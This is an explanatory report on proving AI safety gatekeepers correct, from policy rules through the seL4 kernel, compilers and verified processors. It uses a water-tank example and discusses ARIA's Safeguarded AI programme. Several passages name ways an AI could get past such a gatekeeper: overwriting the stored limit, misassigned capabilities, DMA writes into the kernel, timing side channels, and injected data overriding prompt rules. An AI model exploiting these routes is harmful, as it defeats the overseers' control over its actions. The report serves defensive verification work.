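# Proving a Safety Gatekeeper Correct, from Software to Hardware, and What Such a Proof Assumes

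## What is a safety gatekeeper, and what does it mean to prove one correct?

A safety gatekeeper is a component that stands between an artificial intelligence (AI) system and the things the system can act on, such as a pump, a bank account or a folder of files. Every action the AI proposes must pass through the gatekeeper, which blocks any action it cannot show to be safe. The idea of a checkpoint that no program can bypass comes from computer security. The hope of building one without errors comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves theorems about programs and machines. In 2024 a group of AI researchers and a British public research funder proposed gatekeepers as a way to use powerful AI without first trusting it.

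Suppose an AI controls a pump that fills a water tank, and the tank overflows if the level would rise above 10 m. Once a second the AI sends a command u, a number between 0 (pump off) and 1 (full power). One second at full power raises the level by 0.2 m. The gatekeeper sits between the AI and the pump. It reads the level gauge, adds 0.2u, and passes the command on only if the sum is at most 10; otherwise the pump stays off for that second. At 9.7 m the AI may pump at full power. At 9.9 m full power would raise the level to 10.1 m, so the gatekeeper blocks that command, but it would allow u = 0.5.

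### The reference monitor

The checkpoint half of the idea comes from Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study concluded that no commercial system of the day could safely allow this. The danger was that a user with a legitimate account could write programs to take over the operating system, the program that shares a computer's processor and memory among all the others. Teams that attacked systems to test their security had broken into every one they were known to have tried. Anderson still considered such tests weak evidence, because a failed attack would leave the system's security unknown.

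Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. It had to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Any program exempt from its checks would count as part of the security machinery and have to meet the same standards. In the more technical *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson explained that being small enough meant the mechanism "must be capable of being proved to be correct".

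The tank's gatekeeper needs the same properties. A second control wire to the pump would defeat it, and so would an AI able to change the stored 10 to an 11. One of Anderson's own cases, a Honeywell machine, shows more clearly why size matters. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own stretch of memory, but the check lapsed whenever the operating system did work on the user's behalf. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to check.

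Researchers now apply the design to AI agents, models that act by calling software tools. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), the monitor suspends each tool call, computes the state that would follow, as the tank's gatekeeper does with its sum, and then blocks or commits the call. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains that a rule in the prompt, the text that instructs the model, cannot do this job because the model receives the rule and the untrusted data as one stream of text, and the data can override the rule. Moving the check to a second AI model outside the agent leaves a related weakness, because that model still reads text the agent wrote.

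### World model, specification, verifier

Anderson's monitor consulted a list of permissions. For the tank no such list will do, because whether "full power" is acceptable depends on what the water will do next. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, built their proposal around that problem. It has three parts:

- A world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. For the tank: the new level equals the old level plus 0.2u.
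- A safety specification, a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. For the tank: the level never exceeds 10 m.
- A verifier, which produces a checkable guarantee that the AI, or each of its outputs, meets the specification relative to the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, but harm depends on what those outputs lead to. Their guarantee can be a proof that no violation will occur or an upper bound on the probability of one.

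They grade each part by how much safety it would give if it worked. Specifications run from level 0, no specification, to level 7, a complete encoding of everything humans might want in every context. The tank's specification is level 3, a hand-written rule for one limited property. Its verifier would reach level 10, the top grade, which requires a proof short enough for people to read. Several of their own examples, including a household robot and a medical adviser, are far harder because the specification would have to define harm. People disagree about whether anyone can build an adequate world model for such settings.

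The scheme is appealing partly because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. An untrusted AI can search for the proof, and a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it. However, *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed formal system can certify every safe behaviour once the behaviours become complex enough. A gatekeeper that blocks whatever it cannot show to be safe will therefore refuse some safe actions in a complex enough setting, though the tank's rule is simple enough to avoid this. The paper suggests that each decision come with its own proof, so that the gatekeeper only has to check it.

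### ARIA's attempt to build one

The British funder was the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), whose Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, is also the first author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) described a "gatekeeper" much more ambitious than a check on a pump. Advanced AI models would help people write the world model and the specification, search for the proofs, and train a controller that was easy to verify. ARIA planned to fund the tools, the machine learning and real applications, with electricity grids and supply chains among the candidates.

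The engineering also had a political aim. Dalrymple hoped to create a scientific consensus that this route could make superhuman AI safe to use in under 15 years, while yielding more than 5% of unconstrained AI's economic value along the way. Under those conditions, according to a simple game-theoretic model in the thesis, it would be rational for rival AI powers to agree to use such AI only behind gatekeepers.

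In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models would probably soon acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. In the new thesis of May 2026, the next director, Nora Ammann, moved the freed £18 million into verification tools. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become "less likely", and that the programme would instead work on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

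The reason seems to be that powerful models are more widely available than ARIA had planned for. On its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, ARIA explains that it had planned its physical demonstrations around the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which events then falsified. An agreement to run dangerous models only behind gatekeepers does much less good once anyone can run them without one. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. The setback therefore concerned the prospects for a treaty-like agreement, and it leaves open whether an installed gatekeeper can be proved to work.

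### What a proof establishes

A test runs a system on some inputs, while formal verification aims to prove a statement about all of them. This requires a formal model, a mathematical description of the system, because theorems can't be proved directly about a physical device such as a pump. It also requires a specification to prove. People usually write the proof in a proof assistant, a program that accepts an argument only if every step follows from the rules of logic. A small program within the assistant, called the proof kernel, checks the steps, so bugs in the rest of the assistant can't let a false theorem through.

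The tank's theorem is short enough to prove by hand. Write h(t) for the true level at the start of second t, m(t) for the gauge reading, and u(t) for the AI's command. Four conditions go in:

- A1. The tank starts at or below the rim: h(0) ≤ 10.
- A2. The sensor reads true: m(t) = h(t).
- A3. The pump obeys: in a second when the gatekeeper passes u(t), the pump adds at most 0.2u(t) metres, and in a second when the gatekeeper blocks, it adds nothing.
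- A4. Water enters only through the pump.

*Claim.* The level never exceeds 10 m.

*Proof.* By A1 the level is at most 10 at the start. Suppose it is at most 10 at the start of second t. If the gatekeeper blocks the command, then by A3 and A4 the level does not rise during that second. If the gatekeeper passes the command, then m(t) + 0.2u(t) ≤ 10, so by A2 also h(t) + 0.2u(t) ≤ 10, and by A3 and A4 the level stays at or below that sum throughout the second. Either way it is at most 10 when second t + 1 begins, and the argument repeats. ∎

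The claim does not depend on the AI's goals, training or intelligence. It holds for every sequence of commands, including the worst one a brilliant saboteur could devise, and this is the main attraction of gatekeepers. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) takes the same approach to software agents. Its proof treats the AI as a source of arbitrary actions and shows that the layer around it lets out only the actions the policy permits.

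The gatekeeper needs to test the level one second ahead, because a rule that checked only whether the current level is at or below 10 m would allow full power at 9.9 m and flood the floor. Software can often detect an error and undo it, but Mitsch and Platzer (2018) observe in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that time cannot be reversed in a physical system.

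They also give the general pattern of such theorems, A → [α\*]S. This means that if the assumptions A hold at the start, every run of the model α, repeated any number of times, stays within the specification S. The standard way to prove this is to find an inductive invariant, a condition J such that A implies J, each step of the model preserves J, and J implies S. For the tank, J is the same as the specification, "the level is at most 10", because this pump can stop at once.

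Most equipment is harder to control. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre tank whose inlet valve, once open, has to stay open for three seconds. Up to six litres can flow in during that time while nothing flows out, so the gatekeeper, which the paper calls a shield, blocks the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. An algorithm computed this limit by treating safety as a game between the controller and the tank, and ruling out every move after which the tank could force an overflow. Newer tools also account for chance. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents one that computes the risk of each action in each state and masks the actions whose risk is above a chosen threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.001.

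### The conditions attached

Every result of this kind has the form "if assumptions A1 to An hold, the model satisfies specification S". When an assumption fails, the theorem remains true but no longer applies. If the gauge sticks at 9.5 m, the gatekeeper approves full power every second while the water runs over the rim, and A1 to A4 still imply the claim. In the game used by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield wins any run in which the real tank departs from the model, because the shield only has to work in environments that match its model.

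Some assumptions are known to be false as written. *Governable AI* (2025) proves that, "under the premises of this paper", the command that finally reaches the equipment is acceptable whatever the AI outputs. One premise is that two different inputs never share a hash, which is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a piece of data. No real hash function can satisfy this premise, because there are more possible inputs than fingerprints. The proof does not use the weaker and more reasonable assumption that engineers rely on, which is that two inputs with the same hash are too hard to find.

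Writing the assumptions down is still useful. *HyPLC* (2019) describes translating real controller code from a water-treatment testbed into a formal model to prove that the tanks stay within their limits. The attempt showed that without bounds on the flow rates and on the time between checks, a tank could overflow. The code became provably safe only after a change to the thresholds at which it acted. In the simpler tank, the bounds on flow and time are the figures "0.2 m" and "one second".

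### The layers under the rule

So far the theorem is about a rule in real-number arithmetic, but a processor works with rounded numbers. The number 0.2 has no exact binary form, so a rounding error can put the computed sum on the wrong side of 10. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) treats this gap as needing its own proof and describes VeriPhy, a tool that generates machine code from a verified model in provably correct steps.

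The general technique for closing such gaps is a refinement proof, which shows that the more abstract description allows every behaviour of the more detailed one. If the abstract rule never overfills the tank and the program refines the rule, the program never overfills it either. Without this step, the proof covers only a design, which the actual code may not follow. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026) reports checks at both levels for an agent's gate. One tool proved that a logical model of the gate refuses when something goes wrong, and another checked the decision function in the shipped code for every possible input.

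A gatekeeper rests on a stack of such descriptions, with physical equipment at the bottom:

| Layer | Its part in the tank's gatekeeper | A fault there that would void the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The rule: pass u only if level + 0.2u ≤ 10 | Someone enters the rim height as 11 |
| Checking program | Code that reads the gauge, does the sum and passes or blocks | The code uses the previous second's reading |
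| Operating system | Runs the check on time and keeps other programs out of its memory | The AI's program overwrites the stored limit |
| Compiler | Translates the code into processor instructions | The translation drops the comparison |
| Instruction set architecture (ISA) | The contract that defines what each instruction does, as software sees it | The contract leaves open a case the code depends on |
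| Register-transfer level (RTL) | The chip's design as registers and the logic between them | The logic departs from the ISA for one rare input |
| Physical chip | Silicon that carries out the design | A stored bit flips and the 10 becomes a larger number |
| Sensors and actuators | The gauge and the pump | The gauge sticks, or the pump runs on after a stop command |

Refinement proofs can in principle link the layers from the policy down to the RTL, since each layer is a description. The chip, the gauge and the pump are physical objects, so a theorem applies to them only under assumptions like A2 and A3. The trusted computing base consists of all the unproved hardware, software and definitions whose failure could break the claimed property. It always includes the specification. Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the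 assumptions around them, which people will have to audit with particular care.

Moon and Varshney proved a small framework for AI agents correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The trusted base they list includes the policy itself, the definitions that tie the abstract model to the concrete one, and Dafny's verifier and compiler. They also assume that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the interface they checked, so Anderson's "always invoked" becomes a premise of the proof instead of a property of the design. The operating system and the hardware lie outside the proof, and they recommend ordinary isolation software to limit the damage from faults there. As an example of such a fault, they cite a flaw in the Linux operating system that let a program gain privileges it should not have and went unnoticed for nearly a decade.

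Anderson made a similar assumption in the 1972 study, noting that the reference monitor concept depends on hardware that works properly or tolerates its own faults. No one could guarantee such hardware at the time, but Anderson judged from experience with large shared systems that the problem had little effect on security, "except for a few isolated incidents".

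## How far can the operating system and other software be proved correct?

The operating systems that Anderson examined in 1972 were too large for anyone to check, and mainstream ones have since grown to tens of millions of lines of code. A proof had to start with something smaller. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. A microkernel is a kernel that leaves out everything that can run with fewer privileges, including file storage, networking and drivers (the programs that operate individual devices). In 2009 an Australian team finished a correctness proof for a microkernel called seL4. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, presented it as the first for a complete, general-purpose kernel. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, lists mass-produced electric cars and national security systems among the kernel's later uses.

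A gatekeeper needs a kernel like this to keep programs apart. On a seL4 machine, the tank's gatekeeper, the AI's program and the pump's driver would each run in a separate compartment. A program can reach something outside its compartment only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token that grants certain rights over one object. The AI's program would hold a capability to send messages to the gatekeeper, but not one for the pump. Whether the AI can bypass the gatekeeper or overwrite its stored limit then depends on whether the kernel enforces these capabilities.

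### From specification to C code

The 2009 proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification, M_A, defines what each call to the kernel does. The executable specification, M_E, adds the data structures and algorithms. The third, M_C, is the C program. The team proved that M_E refines M_A and that M_C refines M_E, so M_C also refines M_A.

Both proofs use forward simulation. The prover defines a relation R that pairs each state σ of the more detailed description with the abstract states s that it represents. The prover then shows that whenever R(s, σ) holds and the kernel can step from σ to σ′, the abstract description can step from s to some s′ with R(s′, σ′). If the two descriptions start in related states, the code can never do anything that the specification forbids. In the model, user programs can do anything, including malicious acts, just as the tank's theorem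 covered any sequence of commands.

The team spent most of its labour on invariants and proved more than 150 of them. One group concerns the reuse of memory, where a mistake could leave the AI's program holding a reference to memory that now belongs to the gatekeeper. For speed, before the kernel reuses a block, it checks only whether the block's capability has any descendants in a family tree of capabilities. This check is enough because two invariants guarantee that every object in use has a capability pointing to it, and that any capability pointing into a block descends from the block's own capability. If the block's capability has no descendants, the block therefore contains nothing in use.

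The result is functional correctness, meaning that the C code does what the specification describes and nothing more. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes, enters an endless loop or fails because of a malformed request. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could call this a proof that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the specification is easier to examine because it uses simpler concepts and is a third the size of the C code when both are in the same notation.

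Verification also uncovered 144 defects in the C code, beyond the 16 already found through student projects and early work on another processor. Many were simple slips. For example, a chip on the board returned 0xFF to signal "no interrupt", but in one place the code compared the value with zero.

### Integrity and confidentiality

A kernel could match its specification and still fail to keep applications apart if the specification were poor. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes later proofs that the specification itself has certain security properties. Integrity means that an application cannot modify data without authorisation. Availability means that it cannot interfere with another application's access to resources, and confidentiality means that it cannot obtain another application's information without authorisation.

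Integrity matters most for the tank, because it keeps the AI's program from changing the stored 10 to an 11. Confidentiality would matter if the gatekeeper held a secret, such as a key for signing approved commands. It is harder to prove than integrity because it compares two runs of the machine instead of concerning one at a time. If the two runs differ only in the gatekeeper's secret, the AI's program must see the same thing in both. Refinement does not automatically preserve confidentiality. For example, a specification that let the kernel return any number would permit code that always returned the secret.

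Both theorems depend on how the system is configured. Integrity fails if the designer gives two supposedly isolated programs write access to each other. Confidentiality holds only between domains, which are groups of programs that the kernel runs in fixed turns on the processor. Until 2026, developers had to fix this timetable for the life of the system. Proofcraft (2026), the company that now does much of the seL4 proof work, proved a version of the kernel that can switch timetables while running.

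### Taking the compiler out of trust

The 2009 proof stopped at the C code and assumed that the compiler translated it correctly. seL4's developers use GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and does have bugs. For example, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) includes a fix for a call that GCC 14.2 translated wrongly on one type of processor.

One solution is to prove the compiler correct. Xavier Leroy's CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked theorem that any output it produces behaves only in ways the source program allows. The theorem applies only if the source program is free of undefined operations, such as writing past the end of an array. It covers compilation only as far as assembly language, a readable form of processor instructions, so the tools that turn assembly into a finished program remain in the trusted computing base. The theorem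 also relies on CompCert's own definition of C. The official definition is ambiguous in places, and a kernel proof that used a different reading could not be combined with CompCert's theorem.

The seL4 team instead leaves GCC unproved and checks the binary it produces. One tool translates each function in the binary into logic, using a formal model of the processor's instructions. Another translates the matching C function, using the same definition of C as the kernel proof. Automatic solvers then try to prove that the two translations agree. If GCC has made an error, the attempt fails and the developers know not to ship that binary. The check must be rerun for every build, but it covers the linker (the tool that joins compiled pieces together) as well as the compiler. Two of the solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, give less assurance than the proof assistants used elsewhere in the chain.

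A proof can also start from the binary and ignore the source code, so it doesn't rely on the compiler being correct. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about the machine code of a whole program running under Linux. A gatekeeper verified this way would still depend on Linux, which is far too large to verify with the methods used on seL4.

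### What the proof cost

Published figures for the effort spent on seL4 range from 11 to 25 person-years because they cover different work. Klein and colleagues put the proof specific to seL4 at 11 person-years, and Heiser repeats that number. General proof tools and libraries took another 9, bringing the proof effort to 20. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 more. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives about 25 for everything, including documentation. The team expected a second kernel of the same kind to take 8 to 10 person-years in total.

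In 2009 the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and its proof had 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of code. By 2026 the kernel had grown to between 10,000 and 12,000 lines. The proofs had grown to well over a million lines and now cover more properties and processors.

Heiser argues that this was no more expensive than conventional high-assurance engineering. The comparison depends on a rule of thumb for the cost of certification, which the team has reported in two versions. The 2009 paper gives $10,000 per line, or $87 million for seL4, while the group's website gives $1,000 per line, or $8.7 million. Heiser's argument probably holds with either figure, since even the lower one works out to almost $400,000 for each of the 22 person-years spent on the kernel and its proof.

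Size is the greater obstacle. Heiser cites evidence that proof effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. At that rate, a kernel with a specification ten times as large would need about 1,100 person-years, and proving Linux correct would be infeasible. Splitting a system into separately proved modules slows this growth, but a microkernel's parts depend on one another too closely for this to help much. AI may change these estimates. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a language model proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

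### seL4's own list of assumptions

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists seven conditions that seL4's proofs assume, and any gatekeeper that ran on seL4 would depend on all of them.

About 340 lines of the kernel on Arm processors are hand-written assembly, which the proof assumes is correct. (Klein and colleagues counted 600 in 2009.) Among other things, these lines save and restore the registers, the processor's working storage, when the kernel switches between programs. If they missed a register, the gatekeeper might resume its calculation with a number left there by the AI's program. In July 2026 the developers fixed a fault in the switching code that let one guest operating system on an Arm machine overwrite another's value in a register called PAR_EL1. Verified configurations also had the fault, but it did not affect ordinary applications.

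The proof also leaves out about 1,200 lines of boot code. It assumes that the kernel is already in memory and in a consistent state, just as A1 in the tank's theorem assumes that the water starts below the rim. Boot code that left the AI's program with access to the gatekeeper's memory would break isolation before the theorem applied.

The proof does not cover how the kernel manages the processor's caches, which hold copies of recently used memory, or its translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which holds copies of the tables that determine which memory each program may use. If the kernel failed to clear an outdated TLB entry, the AI's program could keep using memory that now belonged to the gatekeeper. The July 2026 release also fixed a fault in this area that the developers rated critical. On 32-bit Arm, a program could crash the kernel by requesting cache maintenance on memory that was no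 longer mapped. Every earlier version had the fault, including verified configurations, but the usual frameworks for building on seL4 do not give components the capabilities needed to trigger it. Such a crash is harmless for the tank only if the pump switches off when the gatekeeper stops sending signals.

Virtual memory, the hardware mechanism that gives each program its own view of memory, is a subtler case. The proof fully covers its use to protect programs from one another, but the kernel's own memory accesses go through the same mechanism. The team worked out by hand which conditions must hold for those accesses to behave normally, then proved that they do hold. The proof assistant would not have alerted the team to a missing condition, so the Foundation asks readers to trust that there is none.

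Some devices write to memory without going through the processor, which is called direct memory access (DMA). The proof assumes that the machine has no such devices or that they work correctly. Network cards use DMA, and so do the accelerator chips that run large AI models, so a gatekeeper that shares a machine with its AI would have this problem from the start. If the AI controlled a device driver, it could make the device overwrite the kernel. The usual protection is an IOMMU, a unit that restricts the memory each device can reach, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, none of the proofs take it into account. The remaining option is to prove the driver for every DMA device correct.

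The hardware must also behave as the formal model predicts, stay within its rated operating conditions, and be free from tampering. If a processor computes 9.9 + 0.2 wrongly, the floor can flood even though the kernel and gatekeeper are both correct.

The last condition concerns only confidentiality. The proof assumes that the model includes every channel information can flow through, which the Foundation acknowledges is false. Timing is the main omission. The AI's program might work out what the gatekeeper was doing by timing its own memory accesses, though it could not alter the gatekeeper's data that way. Researchers are working on a proof that covers timing, but some processors make one impossible. Sison (2026) notes that the x86 and Arm chips tested earlier had no instruction to clear some of their internal state, so no kernel could close every channel on them.

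The Foundation also assumes that higher-order logic is consistent and that the proof assistant checked this proof correctly. It considers these two assumptions much safer than the seven above. The record supports this view. Since 2009 nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code, while small defects have turned up in every class of unproved code. Later in 2026 the developers audited the unproved parts of the verified configurations and thanked Anthropic in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* for reporting some of the issues.

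### Which versions have proofs

"seL4" covers many versions of the kernel, and each proof holds for particular processors and settings. In the table, "time budgets" refers to MCS, a newer set of features that can cap each program's share of processor time and so keep the AI's program from taking the time the gatekeeper needs.

| Processor | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary matches C code | C code proved with time budgets |
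|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, 32-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, design only |
| Arm, 32-bit, with virtual machines | Yes | No | No | No |
| Arm, 64-bit | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | No | In progress |
| RISC-V, 64-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, since June 2026 |
| Intel-type (x86), 64-bit | Yes | No | No | No |

All of these proofs are for a single processor core. seL4 has a multicore version, but it has no proof, and users have found defects in it. Proofcraft is working on an alternative, the static multikernel, in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel.

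The servers that run large AI models have many cores and many DMA devices, so no seL4 proof covers them. But the gatekeeper could run alone on a small single-core board and receive the AI's commands over a cable. The AI's accelerators then could not access the gatekeeper's memory, and the AI and the gatekeeper would share no caches. The board would still need a driver for the cable connection.

### Verified hypervisors in the cloud

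Cloud companies have to isolate programs on much larger machines. They use hypervisors, programs that let several operating systems share one computer, each inside a virtual machine. In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (2021), Li, Li and colleagues showed how to prove security properties of KVM, a widely used hypervisor. They split it into a small core and a set of untrusted services, so that a proof about the core was enough to establish those properties.

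Amazon has put a similar division into commercial service. Its Nitro Isolation Engine is a small component beneath the main hypervisor that controls the tables determining which memory each virtual machine can use. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, lists what Amazon's team proved in about 260,000 lines of models and proofs:

- Functional correctness: every operation, such as creating a virtual machine or assigning memory to it, behaves as specified. The engine also always finishes its work and makes no memory errors.
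- Confidentiality: nothing about a virtual machine's state leaks out beyond the flows that the specification permits.
- Integrity: an operation on one virtual machine leaves the private state of every other unchanged.

These theorems cover the engine's source code, which is written in a restricted form of the programming language Rust. Mulligan mentions no proof about the compiled binary in the announcement, so Rust's compiler appears to remain in the trusted computing base. The team used other tools to separately verify the locks that coordinate several cores, which suggests that no single theorem combines these results. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, now runs the engine on all servers built around its Graviton5 chip. A company called Neutrality is extending seL4's proof to its own cloud platform, Atoll.

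A customer could put an AI in one Graviton5 virtual machine and a gatekeeper in another, and Amazon's theorems would support the claim that the AI cannot alter the gatekeeper's memory. The theorems would not cover the operating system, such as Linux, that the gatekeeper ran on inside its virtual machine.

### What else a gatekeeper needs

Attackers have had several chances to break systems built on seL4. Between 2012 and 2017, the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme of the US military research agency DARPA rebuilt the software of a quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter with seL4 and other high-assurance components. Professional attackers had the source code. On the helicopter, they also started with full control of a virtual machine on the mission computer, as if an earlier attack had succeeded, but they could not break out of it or disrupt the flight.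 At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2021, DARPA invited visitors to steal a drone protected by seL4. Heiser reports that no one compromised it.

Failed attacks like these are weak evidence by Anderson's standard. The helicopter exercise tested whether attackers could escape from a compartment, not whether a component with rightful access to the controls would make good decisions, which is the gatekeeper's whole job.

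A proof of the kernel doesn't cover those decisions either. In Andronick's *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, isolation is only one of four requirements for a secure system. The others are a sound policy, a correct initial set-up, and correct behaviour from every component the policy trusts.

In the tank, the gatekeeper's checking program is such a component. Someone has to prove that it implements the rule, taking rounding errors into account, and that the compiled program still does. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes work on CakeML, a proved compiler for application software that could provide the second proof. The check must also finish within its one-second limit. For that, seL4 has analyses of the longest time a kernel operation can take, originally for an old Arm chip and more recently for open-source RISC-V processors.

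Setting up the system mostly means deciding which programs hold which capabilities. The AI's program should be able to send messages to the gatekeeper, and only the gatekeeper should be able to command the pump's driver. If an engineer mistakenly gave the AI's program a capability for the pump's driver, the kernel would let the AI bypass the gatekeeper, and every theorem about seL4 would still be true. seL4 has a language for describing the intended distribution of capabilities and a program that creates it at start-up, but the Foundation lists a proof that the program does this correctly only for a 32-bit Arm configuration. That proof shows only that the machine matches the written description, so a person still has to check the description.

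The drivers for the gauge and the pump need proofs too, because a driver that returned an old reading would break A2, just as a stuck gauge would. Drivers are notoriously the most error-prone part of an operating system. Heiser's group is trying to make them small enough to prove correct in LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4 from many simple components. Its driver for one network controller has 569 lines of code, compared with 4,775 in the Linux equivalent. Early attempts suggest that automatic tools can verify components of this size one at a time, because seL4 enforces the boundaries between them. The group expects to finish verifying LionsOS in 2027.

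## Can the proof be carried down into the hardware?

The software proofs described so far stop at the ISA and assume that the chip obeys it. Bevier, Hunt and Young (1987), in *Toward Verified Execution Environments*, warned that even proved code leaves a "considerable assurance gap" between the specified system and compiled code running on hardware. Several teams have narrowed that gap by joining a software proof to a proof about a processor's design.

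### Joining two proofs at the ISA

An ISA model defines a function, Next, that takes the contents of the registers and memory and returns their contents after one instruction. Suppose a team has proved two theorems that both use it:

- Software: if the gatekeeper's machine code is in memory at the start, then applying Next again and again produces only pump commands that the rule allows.
- Processor: for every number k of instructions there is a number m of clock cycles after which the circuit's registers and memory match the result of applying Next k times.

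Together they imply that the circuit produces only pump commands that the rule allows. Next no longer appears in the conclusion, so nobody has to trust it. Suppose two instructions were mixed up in Next, so that "add" subtracts. A processor that adds would then fail its proof. A processor with the same mix-up would pass, but the software proof would succeed only if the gatekeeper's code were correct on a machine where "add" subtracts. Either way, the mistake cannot lead to a false theorem about the pump.

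This works only if both proofs use exactly the same Next. Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) observe in *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* that bugs are common at such interfaces because the developers on either side make subtly different assumptions.

### The stack of 1989

Computational Logic, Inc. built the first such chain. *Special Issue on System Verification* (Bevier, Hunt and colleagues, 1989) describes its four components, all checked with the Nqthm theorem prover. Warren Hunt designed a processor, the FM8502, gate by gate and proved that it implemented its instruction set. J Moore proved the correctness of an assembler and linker for it, William Young that of a compiler for a small Pascal-like language, and William Bevier that of a simple operating system kernel. According to Boyer and Moore in *Mechanized Formal Reasoning about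 Programs and Computing Machines*, the kernel was for a similar machine rather than the FM8502 itself.

Nobody could manufacture the FM8502. Its design included unrealistic fan-out, with some gates having to drive more gates than a real gate can. The proof was unaffected because the formal model did not limit fan-out.

Hunt and Bishop Brock solved the problem by writing manufacturing rules into the formal language for their next processor, the FM9001. Brock, Hunt and Kaufmann (1994), in *The FM9001 Microprocessor Proof*, explain that they ran each circuit they had proved through the chip maker's software. When the software rejected one, they tightened the definition of a legal design. LSI Logic received the finished design in July 1991 and delivered chips about six weeks later. More than two years of testing found no flaw in them. Moore then adapted the assembler to the new chip, and Matt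 Wilding proved a program that plays the game Nim perfectly and ran it on the chip.

The stack was too limited for a gatekeeper. Its programming languages had no input or output, so a program written in them could not read a gauge or switch a pump.

### CakeML on Silver

Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, joined the CakeML compiler to a new processor called Silver, which they proved correct down to its description in Verilog, a standard language for writing RTL. For their word-counting program, they proved that the circuit eventually halts after printing either the right count or, if the program runs out of memory, only the beginning of the right output. The proof assumes that the program and a text of up to about 5 MB are in memory at the start, and that the memory and other external devices behave as modelled. They proved the same kind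 of theorem for the CakeML compiler running on Silver. The compiler is a far larger program than any simple gatekeeper, but on Silver it needs about four hours to compile a one-line program that a modern Intel processor compiles in two or three seconds.

Joining the proofs also uncovered two problems in the compiler's theorem, which the team corrected. One assumption, about how addresses line up in memory, was self-contradictory, so the theorem as written applied to no machine. The other problem appeared when the first programs failed to run on Silver because the memory layout and start-up code were slightly wrong. The theorem did not rule out this failure because it treated a failed start-up check as running out of memory.

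Lööw and colleagues say that the trusted computing base at the bottom of their stack still includes their formal definition of Verilog, the Xilinx software that turned the Verilog into a working circuit, the memory chips, and some unproved Verilog that connects the processor to the board. A Python script, running under Linux on a separate Arm processor, loaded the programs and handled the output. The team chose this set-up for convenience and could have replaced it with something much simpler.

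For the tank, the theorem's main weakness is the word "eventually", which sets no limit on the number of clock cycles, while the gatekeeper must answer within one second. Wilding proved limits on the number of instructions executed by programs on the 1989 stack's successor, but converting these limits to seconds also requires a limit on how long each instruction takes.

### The light switch

The closest thing to a fully proved gatekeeper is a device that turns a light on and off on command from a network. Erbsen and colleagues modeled its application, drivers, compiler and RISC-V processor together in the proof assistant Coq and proved a single theorem about the whole system. By this theorem, whatever arrives over the network, the processor's exchanges with its devices always follow a pattern the specification allows, so the light changes only as a valid command requires.

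This system would be nearly the tank's gatekeeper if it controlled a pump instead of a light. Untrusted messages come in, a proved program decides what to do about them, and a proved driver acts. The system is small and has no operating system. A gatekeeper on its own board could also do without one, because no other program would share the processor. The engineers would still have to add a driver for the gauge, a proof of the tank's rule, and a time limit. Erbsen and colleagues designed the proof so that others could extend the system without redoing the rest.

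*The Verified IoT Lightbulb* (Chlipala, Erbsen and Gruetter, 2020), an earlier talk on the project, described swapping the proved hardware and the proved software separately into a system of mainstream parts. Each worked with its mainstream counterpart, which is some evidence that the shared ISA model describes real RISC-V machines. *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* later extended the software side by combining libraries proved in different languages and with different tools into one result.

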